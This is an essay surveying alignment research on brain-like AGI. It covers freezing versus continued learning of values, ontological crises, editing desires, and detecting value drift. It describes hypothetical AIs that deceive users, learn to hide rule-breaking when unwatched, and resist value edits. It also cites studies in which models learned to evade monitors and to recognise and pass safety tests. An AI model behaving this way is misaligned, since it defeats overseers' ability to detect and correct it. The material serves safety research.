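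The turning point would also be hard to see. Photographs set aside for testing have correct labels, so they reveal when a model has learned noise. If the developers of the inspection assistant set aside some users for testing, those users would prefer good news too, and the assistant's score with them would keep rising as it learned to gloss over faults. The developers would need another measure of honesty, such as whether the assistant reports faults they had planted in machines.

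*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports Byrnes on the wider point. It argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps competent behavior carry over to new situations much more than it helps behavior that accords with human values. On this view, overfitting is not the main obstacle. A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that the words "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest a happy medium, but a system can have both problems at once. Its desires may already fit some flaws in the reward function while still being too crude for situations it has not met.

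The same commenter questioned whether a system would need to learn a desire to avoid getting caught, since it might simply work out that misleading people undetected was a good way to achieve its other goals. Byrnes replied that both could happen. A runner may avoid stubbing a toe because it hurts or because of next week's marathon, and an AGI that has been punished whenever it was caught may likewise find getting caught unpleasant in itself. The commenter's version is a bigger problem for a freeze. A learned desire would stay as strong as it was at release, but deception as a means to an end could first appear years later, once the world-model had become good enough to predict that it would work.

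A frozen aversion to misleading people might not prevent this. As the commenter pointed out, a planner with other strong goals could find plans that would mislead people but that the system did not classify as misleading. The aversion would still have some use on easy tasks, where the first workable plan might be honest. On harder tasks the planner would search further, and each improvement in the world-model would give it more plans to search through.

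### The order of experience

The values a freeze preserves also depend on what the system experienced beforehand, and in what order. Suppose a system starts with a value of 0 for speaking frankly and has a learning rate of 0.1. It meets ten customers who reward frankness with 1 and ten who give it a reward of 0. If the ten who reward frankness come first, the value rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.23. If they come last, it ends at 0.65. Freezing the system after these twenty experiences would therefore preserve a value almost three times as high in the second case as in the first. If learning continued and the next fifty experiences were the same in both cases, the gap of 0.42 would shrink to about 0.002.

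Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it a minor peril that makes the system harder to reason about in advance. If learning never stops, people can read the reward function and ask what would score highly, even if they can't foresee the system's detailed tactics, just as they can't predict the next move of the chess program Stockfish. But they can't work out what the system will end up wanting from the reward function alone if learning stops partway. Developers could reduce the problem by freezing several versions, testing them all and releasing the best, though they would then rely heavily on their tests.

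Path-dependence might also help. Another commenter suggested treating the reward function as the starting point for an "alignment curriculum", in which people would talk to an AGI and teach it, much as they raise children, before it became superintelligent. Byrnes answered that a bad enough reward function would defeat any curriculum, and that every reward function published so far is that bad. He also expects lessons to fade while learning continues. A freeze would at least make both good and bad lessons last.

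Programmers might avoid the question of timing by editing the desire in directly. In a 2023 proposal for what he called "mediocre alignment", Byrnes suggested using interpretability tools, which try to identify the concepts inside a network, to find an AGI's concept of "human flourishing". Programmers would edit the value function to make that concept intensely desirable, then stop further updates, or at least prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Wentworth had proposed something similar in 2022. The intended desire would no longer have to be the simplest or the first learned, and the order of experience would matter less. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan because the concept would change.

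### Fixed desires, changing concepts

In Byrnes's account, a concept such as flourishing, helpfulness or following instructions is a loose bundle of associations that change as the system learns. So if a system's motivations rest on such a concept, its desires would in effect drift, even though no reward had altered the value function.

Suppose an AGI's idea of flourishing has four equal parts: health, contentment, friendship and control over one's own life. The value function multiplies their average by 10, and the developers have frozen that multiplier. An ordinary good life scores 0.8 on every part, so its value is 8. A company then invents an implant that produces the feeling of close friendship in people who live alone. Its users score 0.9 for health, 1 for contentment and 0.4 for control. They score 0 for friendship because they have no friends. The average is 0.575, so the AGI values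 their lives at 5.75 and advises against the implant.

Over the next year the AGI studies thousands of papers on loneliness. It finds that a pattern of brain activity predicts the health benefits of friendship better than the number of friends, and it comes to think of friendship as that pattern. The implant produces the pattern perfectly, so its users now score 1 for friendship. Their average rises to 0.825, and the AGI values their lives at 8.25. It begins to recommend the implant to people who already have friends.

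Nobody rewarded the AGI for this, and it has made no factual mistake about health. Its makers would object that the brain pattern was only a sign of what they cared about. Having friends and having that pattern went together in everyday life, so the AGI couldn't learn from its training which of them the word meant. Byrnes would class this as goal misgeneralization, in which motivations go wrong because they are not updated for a new situation, as opposed to specification gaming, in which updates make them worse.

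A freeze could also go wrong if the world-model came to encode things differently as it learned. The frozen value function would keep assigning the same values to the same internal signals, even though those signals now represented different things. While reward-driven learning continues, new rewards correct such mismatches. Without that correction, the system could end up attracted to things that had no connection with its old desires.

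### When the categories themselves change

The most extreme case is an ontological crisis, which can occur when an agent replaces the ontology in which its programmers defined its goal. An ontology here is the set of things that make up the world in the agent's model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The goal hasn't changed, but the agent can't tell which states of the world satisfy it.

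De Blanc proposed translating the goal. The goal, U, is a function that scores each state of the old model, and φ (phi) maps each state of the new model to its nearest counterpart in the old one. To score a new state s, the agent finds its counterpart and looks up the old score, U(φ(s)). Where no single counterpart fits, φ can divide a state among several in proportion.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looked for a φ, and a second function in the opposite direction, that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. It translated a state from one model to the other, predicted the effect of a move there, translated the result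 back and measured the error. It did the same for what the agent would see. The program started from random guesses and settled on several different answers. The best of ten runs gave the following translation.

| Cell in the five-cell model | Counterpart in the four-cell model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right-hand end scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the same table would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Before, the agent could only meet or miss that goal. Now it could also partly meet it, a possibility its programmers never considered.

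De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it would take far too much computation for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the right-hand end, whereas no sensor detects flourishing. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, notes that people who write about such crises usually choose examples with a fairly obvious resolution. Programmers also need to understand an ontology before they can write a goal into it. De Blanc thought they were likely to understand one they had designed, but not one that an agent had learned from experience, which is how a brain-like AGI would acquire its whole ontology.

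People change their picture of the world without losing all their values, but this may offer only limited reassurance if the changes are small. Loss of faith in God is the usual example, and the *Notes* quote Wei Dai's argument, in a 2012 essay, that this is a mild crisis if it is one at all. The former believer's world no longer contains gods, but it still contains the self, other people and inanimate matter. A world of only microscopic particles would be far less familiar. Dai suggested that people seldom make that larger change. They keep their everyday picture and turn to physics when they need it, so nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain before helping someone who has burned a hand. He doubted that this habit would still work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds.

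A brain-like AGI might cope in the same way, by adding new science to its everyday concepts without replacing them. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks this would not be enough for the most capable systems. He argues that any AI able to do pioneering science would have to be open to value drift, because radical inquiry provokes such crises. He finds this reassuring, because a machine devoted to making paperclips would have to avoid that kind of science to stay that way. But physicists accepted quantum mechanics and went on loving their children, so a revolution in one field need not change every value. The risk is greatest when a discovery concerns the thing the system values, as the research on loneliness did.

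### Could the system work out the answer?

Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. A person facing an unfamiliar moral question like this would imagine the situation from several sides, notice how each version felt, and arrive at a view. Byrnes thinks these feelings come from innate social drives, so an AGI without such drives would have nothing comparable to consult. It might form a preference almost at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing, until less cautious systems displaced it. Or it might discard its confused concept of "helpful" and form new concepts, which would start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent.

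He also thinks people underestimate the problem because many of the words for what they want from an AGI partly mean "good". A cook calls a dish "seasoned" or "contaminated" depending on whether they like the result. People asked whether some strange future counts as human flourishing mostly consult their own sense of whether it would be good. Because they supply that judgment themselves, the concept seems to them to extend smoothly to any case. An AGI that had only learned which situations people label "flourishing" could extend the label in ways they would find absurd.

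Millidge doubted the contrast. He pointed out that Claude Opus, a language model, can already use moral intuitions to reason in detail about unfamiliar scenarios. It seems to have acquired these intuitions from some mixture of human writing and later training, and he saw no clear reason why an AGI could not get decent moral instincts the same way. In an earlier essay, he had argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. *A central AI alignment problem* holds instead that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and treats this as one of the field's central technical difficulties.

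Byrnes credits the good behavior of language models mainly to imitation, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to share. He also questions whether the cases that language models handle well are new. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a model asked about a strange technology has often read something similar. He thinks a truly new case would be as far from anything the model has read as the present day is from an ancient Egyptian's experience. This is a fair point about the evidence, but hard to test, because any case people can describe today resembles something they have already imagined. After Millidge pointed out that people may not handle such cases well either, Byrnes wrote that he might have been thinking about this part of the argument wrongly.

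Freezing the value function would make Millidge's hope harder to realize. The AGI could still reason its way to a new moral conclusion and remember it, but the conclusion would remain a belief and not become one of its values. For example, it might know that its makers would object to the implant and still find the implant attractive.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem with concepts precise enough to survive any change of ontology. Byrnes associates this idea with Jeremy Gillen and doesn't consider it hopeless. But he knows of no concept that is precise in every world an AGI might bring about, safe for the AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting people from other, dangerous AGIs. The concept must be precise in future worlds because, to judge a new technology, the AGI must judge the world it would create, where the natural categories may be different.

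Researchers also disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Some expect a frozen AGI to scheme against people and wipe them out, as many expect of an AGI that exploits its reward function. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to bring about a future that is good but falls well short of the best one. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more drastic outcomes, because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would clear up. He admits this is more an impression than an argument.

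### Two dilemmas

In his 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes reduced these difficulties to two dilemmas. He calls one the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a signal keeps labeling things as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest, and the Thought Assessors learn from the labels, so that the AGI reacts to the things themselves. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If it learns from them for a while and then stops, its understanding will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to.

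The choice comes up even in small design decisions, such as how to give an AGI something like Sympathy Reward. Programmers might let it watch videos of people, then find the concept it has formed for happiness and label that concept for the reward function to use. If they keep using smiling faces to correct the label, an AGI that can produce lifelike smiling avatars might come to treat the avatars as happy. If they stop, the AGI might revise its theory of emotion and leave the label attached to a concept that no longer represents happiness.

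Human phobias resemble a reaction that has stopped updating. Someone who fears spiders may learn that garden spiders are harmless and still be afraid after thousands of encounters. The writer Scott Alexander calls this a "trapped prior". In Byrnes's explanation, the Thought Assessor that predicts the fear also triggers it, so each harmless spider seems to confirm the prediction. A global freeze would similarly leave all of an AI's desires unchanged while its beliefs improved.

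The other is the "value drift dilemma". Unless developers lock in certain values, such as that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in rules out moral growth and makes the system brittle. An AGI whose values were locked in a society that accepted slavery might have kept accepting it after everyone else had changed their minds. The belief that torture is bad seems much safer to lock in, but the AGI would still have to apply it to new cases, such as whether running a detailed simulation of a person in pain is torture.

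De Blanc noticed much the same conflict in 2011. He pointed out that an agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. He rejected this approach because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders care about, and the agent may manipulate it.

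Byrnes finds every branch of both dilemmas intuitively unacceptable. He describes rejecting one plan because of one branch, then rejecting the next because of the opposite branch, until no solution seems possible. He now considers this reasoning a mistake, because human societies face the same dilemmas and would even if AGI were impossible. Developers couldn't escape the dilemmas by forbidding an AGI to build anything new either, since he thinks rigorous philosophical thought alone could transform its concepts. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to leave the learning on.

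## Can learning stay on without losing the intended values?

If an AGI keeps learning from reward, its developers need a way to stop a flawed reward function from reshaping its values. They might install one desire and keep every competing desire subordinate to it, let rewards change desires only in certain circumstances, or write a reward function that keeps producing the values they intend.

### One desire above all others

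Byrnes's 2023 plan for "mediocre alignment" would give an AGI a single desire, for "human flourishing", by editing its value function. To find the concept, programmers might show the AGI videos of people using the phrase and record which artificial neurons become active. Those neurons might represent only the act of saying the words, so the programmers would also study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to.

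Byrnes compares the edit to what happens when someone's idol tells them that the moon is wonderful. Moon posters and the idea of going there become appealing, even though the person has learned no new facts about the moon. This happens because the value of a thought depends on the values of the concepts in it. An AGI that valued flourishing in this way would like any plan that involved flourishing. For example, it would recharge its battery so that it could keep helping people.

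Later rewards could undo the edit. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains that the programmers would therefore also patch the learning algorithm to protect the desire for flourishing and keep other desires weaker. The AGI could still pick up new habits and tastes. If flourishing had a fixed value of 100 and every other desire had a ceiling of 10, no amount of praise could raise the desire for approval above 10. But if the value of a plan is the sum of the values of everything it involves, a plan that satisfies eleven lesser desires could score 110. The programmers would also have to limit the combined value of the lesser desires.

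The programmers would also have to make the edit after the AGI understood the concept but before it could hide its thoughts or resist. Byrnes hopes there will be such a period. He chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because programmers can use videos of other people to find the AGI's concept of flourishing. To find its concept of itself being sincerely helpful, they would have to observe it while it was being sincere, and it might behave the same way if it was pretending.

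John Wentworth suggested a similar edit in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an AI will have internal concepts close to the ones people use and a general search process that can look for ways to reach any target. Programmers would find the right concept and the search process, then point the process at the concept. Setting the goal directly would remove the problem of inner alignment. In Byrnes's design, programmers know where the desires are because they wrote the code for the value function, whereas Wentworth's programmers would have to find a search process that the network developed during training. He expects that they would have to redirect it regularly as training went on.

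A commenter doubted that capable systems search in such a general way. The chess program Stockfish evaluates moves with rules of thumb that work only for winning. Those rules and its table of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth had already argued in reply to similar doubts that a system can generate rules of thumb for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a rough guide to the route between any two points. He also described a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Nobody had trained him separately for each task. But Wentworth conceded that most people act mainly from habit.

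*Searching for Goals* tested the idea on a small reinforcement-learning agent in a toy world. It partly redirected the agent's reflexes towards new goals but found no long-range reasoning to redirect. A more capable agent might plan in a way this one didn't, so the result mainly shows that the existence of a general search process is an assumption.

The objection about rules of thumb is less serious for a brain-like AGI, which would have a planner by design. But its value function would still hold many habits that served its old goals. Byrnes suggests letting those old values decay while the learning algorithm assigns new ones to steps that turn out to help people flourish. This need for decay and relearning is a reason to cap the other desires instead of freezing them.

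Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023 because a desire can stay fixed while the concept it attaches to changes. *The pointer resolution problem* makes a related objection to Wentworth's proposal, because an AI's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy. A cap on rival desires keeps the chosen desire strong but doesn't stop its meaning from changing, and it could make such a change more dangerous. When the AGI that studied loneliness began to count a brain implant as friendship, a strong desire to respect people's wishes might have held it back, but the cap would keep any such desire too weak to do so.

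Wentworth also thinks his method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target would be fatal and a change of ontology could leave the target poorly defined. Programmers could repeat the edit whenever the AGI's concepts changed, but an AGI with long-term goals would have a reason to resist the edits after deployment.

### Learning only when someone is there

The second approach lets experience change the system's reactions, but only when the lesson is likely to be right. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this. The brain's innate detectors of physically present people train a learned detector to recognize the thoughts that go with being near someone. When the innate detectors find nobody, the learned detector stops learning but keeps working, so it can still trigger Sympathy Reward at the thought of a distant friend in pain.

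If the learned detector never stopped updating, every thought of an absent friend would teach it that such thoughts occur when nobody is there. With a starting response of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, its response would fall to 0.12 after twenty thoughts, and the discomfort would fade too. Pausing the detector's updates keeps the response at 1. The value function can keep learning meanwhile, because its rewards still include the friend's pain.

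Programmers could apply the same idea to the inspection assistant by letting rewards change the value it assigns to reporting faults only when it inspects machines in which they have planted faults. If reporting a planted fault earned 1 and glossing over it earned 0, that value would rise from 0.8 to 0.93 after ten reports. Praise from users who like good news would not change it.

This might also help with an assistant that can recognize the planted faults. In the earlier example of rule-breaking, an AGI that could tell when it was being watched learned to like unwatched breaches because they brought a reward. Here the assistant would get no such lesson, so its attitude toward unwatched faults would depend on how it generalized from the planted ones. It might still hide a fault as a means to some other goal.

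The main difficulty is choosing the right circumstances and writing code that recognizes them. Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be good enough to detect human faces and speech. But a detector trained only on video might never learn to respond to people the AGI knows through text, and text alone would never trigger the updates that could correct this. A convincing artificial face might also trigger unwanted updates.

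### Reactions that confirm themselves

A learned reaction can also be wrong and stay wrong, as in the phobias that Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors". Psychologists once treated severe fear of dogs, one of his examples, by shutting the patient in a room with a large dog. Even if the dog only wagged its tail, the patient might come out more afraid. Alexander argues that people perceive a mixture of what is in front of them and what they expect. If they expect danger strongly enough, even a calm dog seems terrifying, and the session becomes another bad experience with dogs.

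Byrnes attributes phobias to what he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", in which a Thought Assessor triggers the reaction that it predicts and so finds no error to learn from. A simple model shows how much depends on the weight given to the prediction. Let p be the predicted fear, e the fear that the innate detectors would produce by themselves, and w the weight of the prediction. The fear that the person actually feels is then w·p + (1 − w)·e. The Thought Assessor moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards that feeling:

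p ← p + α(1 − w)(e − p)

For a harmless spider, e is zero. With α at 0.1, the predicted fear halves after about 7 spiders if w is 0, 69 if w is 0.9, and 693 if w is 0.99. If w is 1, the predicted fear never changes.

Therapists now usually begin with something much milder, such as photographs of dogs, then move on to a puppy in a cage, so the patient stays calm enough to notice that nothing bad happens. Programmers might also be able to correct an AGI's prediction directly, but they would first have to know it was wrong.

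The same mechanism helps explain how concern for absent friends can last. It preserves a learned reaction whether or not the reaction is good, so it has to be right when it is first learned.

### The Omega story

The third approach is to design a reward function that the system can keep learning from. Byrnes illustrates it with a thought experiment about Omega, an all-powerful being who hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers to permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses the button. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his wife, and he refuses.

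Byrnes compares this with the rule-breaking AGI in the laboratory. Both he and the AGI could do increasingly serious harm without getting caught, but only the AGI learns to like doing so. He explains that the button does have a consequence for him, because thinking about the aliens suffering immediately makes him feel bad, just as stubbing his toe would.

Suppose the tea is worth 0.1 and the thought of the dying aliens is worth −5. A behaviorist reward function gives 0.1 for pressing the button, while a non-behaviorist one, which also counts the thought, gives −4.9. A learner that keeps updating therefore becomes more willing to press the button under the first function and less willing under the second.

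In 2025, Byrnes attributed part of this difference to selective updating. The aliens may have no faces and speak by gurgling, so they wouldn't trigger his innate detectors even if he met them. The learned detector responds to them anyway and doesn't unlearn that response while they are absent.

He corrected this view in 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, writing that what matters in the Omega story is "pointing the reward function at the right thing", namely the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates without doing this might only give an AGI a lasting fear of getting caught. It could still be entirely ruthless, and would wait to act until it had a very good plan.

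The correction makes the programmers' task clearer but no easier. Their reward function would have to recognize what the AGI believes about other people's feelings. Byrnes considers three ways to do this. Programmers could give the AGI humanlike emotions and let it use them to interpret other people's. They could let it watch people, then find and label the concepts it had formed. Or they could write the concepts by hand, which he suspects is incoherent because the hard part is connecting them to everything else the AGI knows. He leans towards labeling learned concepts, which brings back the dilemma over whether to keep updating the labels.

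If an AGI's reward depends on its beliefs, it could also get reward by deceiving itself about whether people are happy. Byrnes thinks it would usually reject a plan to do so. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't try to convince themselves that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they currently care about the real moon and the false belief would do nothing for it. This reasoning protects the AGI only from deliberate self-deception. It could still drift towards comforting beliefs if they brought reward often enough, as the debt-collecting AGI might if it stopped reading about debtors' families.

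### Could good outcomes crowd out good conduct?

Even an AGI that cared about everyone's happiness might be dangerous. Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward by itself to produce a desire to maximize pleasure, which a superintelligence might satisfy by strapping people to tables and giving them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward counteracts this in people by making them proud to be honest and to respect others' wishes. He therefore wants an AGI to care about both outcomes and its own conduct, but worries that its desire for certain outcomes will gradually override its concern for its conduct.

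He argues that there should be some intermediate strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding everything else, though he admits he doesn't know what that strength is. If it were overwhelmingly strong, the AGI would ruthlessly maximize pleasure, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect.

The right balance could also change as the AGI became more capable. Suppose it scores each plan as k × happiness + conduct, where k is the strength of its sympathy. Helping people who ask for help scores 10 for happiness and 10 for conduct. Drugging everyone scores 100 for happiness and −50 for conduct. If k is 0.3, helping totals 13 and drugging totals −20, so the AGI helps. If it then invents a drug that produces ten times as much happiness, drugging totals 250 and the AGI chooses it. The old balance is now unsafe, even though the AGI's values haven't changed.

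A gradual shift would be harder to prevent, because no single step has to seem like bad conduct. In Byrnes's dialogue with himself, the optimist trusts the AGI to notice where the steps are leading. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent, because the virtuous motives were supposed to be safe on the grounds that they don't aim at distant outcomes, and now they are supposed to make the AGI look ahead and protect the future.

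The optimist answers that an AGI could care about the story of its whole existence and what sort of force it has been in the world. Cooperating with people today and steering them towards a good future would both be part of a story it could be proud of. The pessimist replies that the two will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will care enough about the future when they do. The optimist claims only that the plan might work.

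Human behavior is encouraging evidence, since most people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that simulated a blissful life. The pessimist suspects that human culture is slowly moving in that direction anyway. The optimist points out that nobody directs human culture, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan ahead. That foresight would help only if the AGI used it to protect its standards of conduct, but the AGI could also use it to find a route to universal bliss that didn't violate those standards.

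### An AGI that wants the truth

Byrnes's current favorite plan is what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He says he hates it and expects it to fail, but every other plan seems worse to him. He assumes that one team already has a powerful brain-like AGI and others will build their own within a year or two, or even months. One of those teams may then create a superintelligence that nobody can control.

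The AGI in Byrnes's plan would be able to read every book and website but not alter them. It would try to work out how to protect the world from such a superintelligence, then discuss the options with people. Its main motive would be to find the truth and share it. Byrnes hopes to produce this motive through the desire-first route, which he believes is the source of his own honesty.

The plan would make continued learning somewhat safer. An AGI that acted alone could quickly transform the world with new technology and end up in situations where its old rewards no longer matched what its makers intended. An AGI that gave advice instead could consider many of those situations before they arose, and people would decide what to do. Its idea of a good future would still matter, but less than if it built that future itself.

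Byrnes prefers a truth-seeking AGI to one that simply wants to be helpful. An AGI that sought people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that sought their eventual approval might brainwash them. An AGI that took pride in being a kind assistant might still flatter them, because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather drop the subject. The truth-seeking AGI would keep arguing when it thought the person's mistake was important.

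Some approval would still have to come from real people, since the AGI is supposed to share its ideas with them. Byrnes thinks that wanting their approval could encourage both flattery and respect for democratic fairness. He also thinks the AGI needs to care somewhat about the future. It would study the wrong questions if it cared too little, and would escape and take control if it cared too much. He believes a suitable middle level exists because some people seem to have found it.

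His willingness to annoy people by disagreeing is part of the evidence that honesty can survive without approval. A commenter questioned this, suggesting that people who are confident they are right also half expect others to agree with them eventually. Their honesty would then still depend on approval they expect later. This could be a serious weakness in a superintelligence, which might be persuasive enough to expect agreement even when it was wrong.

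The AGI might also give correct advice and fail to convince anyone. Byrnes expects that protecting the world will require drastic, unpopular action, so people will be tempted to believe more comfortable advice. A record of accurate forecasts or mathematical discoveries might help. Greater persuasive ability might also help, but it would make a dishonest AGI more dangerous.

He admits that his route to honesty looks convoluted. It relies on social drives, a love of understanding and an uncertain interaction between the two, and an engineer who had never seen a human wouldn't think of it. He can't decide whether this makes it fragile or means that there is a simpler principle no one has found yet.

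### Can the AGI guard its own values?

Byrnes tentatively prefers letting the updates continue, partly because human societies already live this way and partly because he hopes an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it. These reasons are in tension, because the first treats human history as a precedent and the second depends on foresight that Byrnes says human culture mostly lacks. Human history is also a weak precedent for a single AGI with no equals, because human values have changed among many people who could resist one another.

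Developers who rely on the AGI's foresight are trusting its values to keep its values good. This is not circular if the argument works like a proof by induction, which shows that something is true at the start and that if it is true at one step, it is true at the next. The developers would first need independent evidence that the AGI starts with good values. They would then need to show that an AGI with good values could recognize and reject harmful changes. Foresight helps only with the second part. If the AGI starts with bad values, foresight will help it preserve those instead.

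The second part also has to hold very reliably. If the AGI has a 99.9% chance of keeping its values intact through each important change and can't repair mistakes, its chance of keeping them through 1,000 such changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99% per change, it is about 90%. An AGI that noticed and reversed its mistakes would do better, but one whose values had already shifted slightly might see nothing to reverse.

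Some changes would be hard to judge even with perfect foresight. An AGI might correctly predict that studying a new moral theory would make it care less about a rule it now values, but it would still have to use its present values to decide whether that change was corruption or growth. If it rejected every such change, its values would be locked in. Byrnes believes the motivations he proposes would be stable even if the AGI could modify itself, provided they worked at all, but he says he "didn't think about it too carefully".

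A commenter on the *Notes* suggested a version that relies less on the AGI's judgment. The AGI would predict where a whole series of changes to itself would lead, and reject the series if it ended in something like torture. It would also need decent values to begin with and some motivation to defer to feedback from people, so that it didn't protect an arbitrary concept left over from the start of its training. That feedback could catch a shift that the AGI no longer recognized as a mistake. But people would have to give the right feedback, and feedback from users led the inspection assistant astray.

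## Can drift be detected and reversed in time?

If developers can't guarantee that an AGI will keep its values, they can still watch for drift and undo it. They could test copies of the inspection assistant on thousands of cases, read its internal signals, and restore an earlier version if the assistant's values had changed for the worse. But they would have to notice the change before it did serious damage and before the system could stop them from reversing it.

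### Safety tests that go out of date

Evaluators usually test an AI system as if it won't change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that this approach fails once a system learns from its users, because the system they are using soon differs from the one evaluators tested. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws and writes secure code by default.

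Over the next six months, CodeBot talks to security researchers and learns far more about exploiting flaws. Other users object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and it learns that giving in satisfies them. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and to answer them more cautiously. The original evaluation no longer describes CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it.

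The essay reports no experiment, but Shao and colleagues found that models became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they learned. Cursor's Composer shows that a product can learn from its users and still be tested, because the company checks each new version before releasing it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit. Developers could also log what the system learns, keep its safety behavior in a part that doesn't change, and let regulators monitor it continuously. The initiative acknowledges that none of these remedies is fully developed, and warns that constant testing could teach the system to pass tests. Developers could reduce this risk by testing a copy and then deleting it, so that the working system never experiences the test. But if they kept only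 the versions that passed, they would still be selecting for the ability to pass.

### What tests of behavior can miss

The most direct check is to give the system the same choices at regular intervals and compare its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) examined how well this works. He trained copies of two small language models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the copies about other matters, such as whether they would take resources a task didn't require.

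One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers behaved almost exactly like one trained only on correct answers. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer on self-interest 30 percentage points less often. A test with reasoning on, the model's usual setting, would have missed the change.

Averages can hide drift too. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, a copy trained entirely on harmful answers scored only 2.6 points lower overall, within the margin of error, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

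Kaplan's models learned from examples, not from reward, so we may be able to infer little about a brain-like AGI from the size of these effects. Still, such a system might also make good decisions after careful thought but bad ones out of habit, so developers would need to test both kinds of decision.

A capable AGI might give answers that its evaluators can't fully judge. Kaplan argues that this matters less for detecting change than for judging quality, because a scorer's errors largely cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after the change. But the scorer would miss a change that affects only what it can't judge. A system that recognizes tests and hides its drift could defeat any test of behavior.

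### Looking inside the system

Byrnes's design could reveal a change before it affected behavior. Programmers could add Thought Assessors that only indicate what the system is thinking about, without influencing it. Byrnes suggests as many as 30,000, one for every word in the dictionary. If the one for "conceal" began to respond whenever the inspection assistant wrote a report, the assistant's developers would have a warning.

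They would have to keep these readings out of the reward function. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever a monitor caught misbehavior in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

People couldn't check all the readings. Byrnes supposes that an AGI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, or about 860,000 a day, and he expects AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster. Software would have to select the thoughts worth examining.

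The readings would also miss concepts that the system had invented. Byrnes compares interpreting such thoughts to using a list of the connections in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's brain to judge how he is doing in a game. Suppose the inspection assistant invents a concept that combines patterns of wear, repair budgets and customers' moods, and uses it to decide which faults to leave out. No word in the dictionary matches this concept, so the readings might show a little of "cost" and a little of "mood", which would look harmless.

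A Thought Assessor with a familiar label, such as "deceive", could still mislead programmers. If they train it on videos of people deceiving one another, it might not respond when the AGI considers deceiving someone itself. Byrnes calls this the "first-person problem" and has no solution he trusts.

Byrnes is more hopeful about a simple monitor that detects when the AGI's concepts no longer fit its situation, without having to understand what the AGI is thinking. The monitor could then make the AGI reject whatever plan it was considering. But if this happened so often that the AGI got nothing done, he expects programmers would make it less and less cautious until it became useful, and it might then no longer be safe.

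The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that future tools will check whether the parts of a network that produce refusals survive each update. Kaplan's results offer some support. In the Qwen copy trained on a mix of answers that was 75% harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the copy trained only on harmful answers, even though the model still behaved well with reasoning on. But earlier training on correct advice had moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful content later did, so an alarm based on it would also have gone off during harmless learning.

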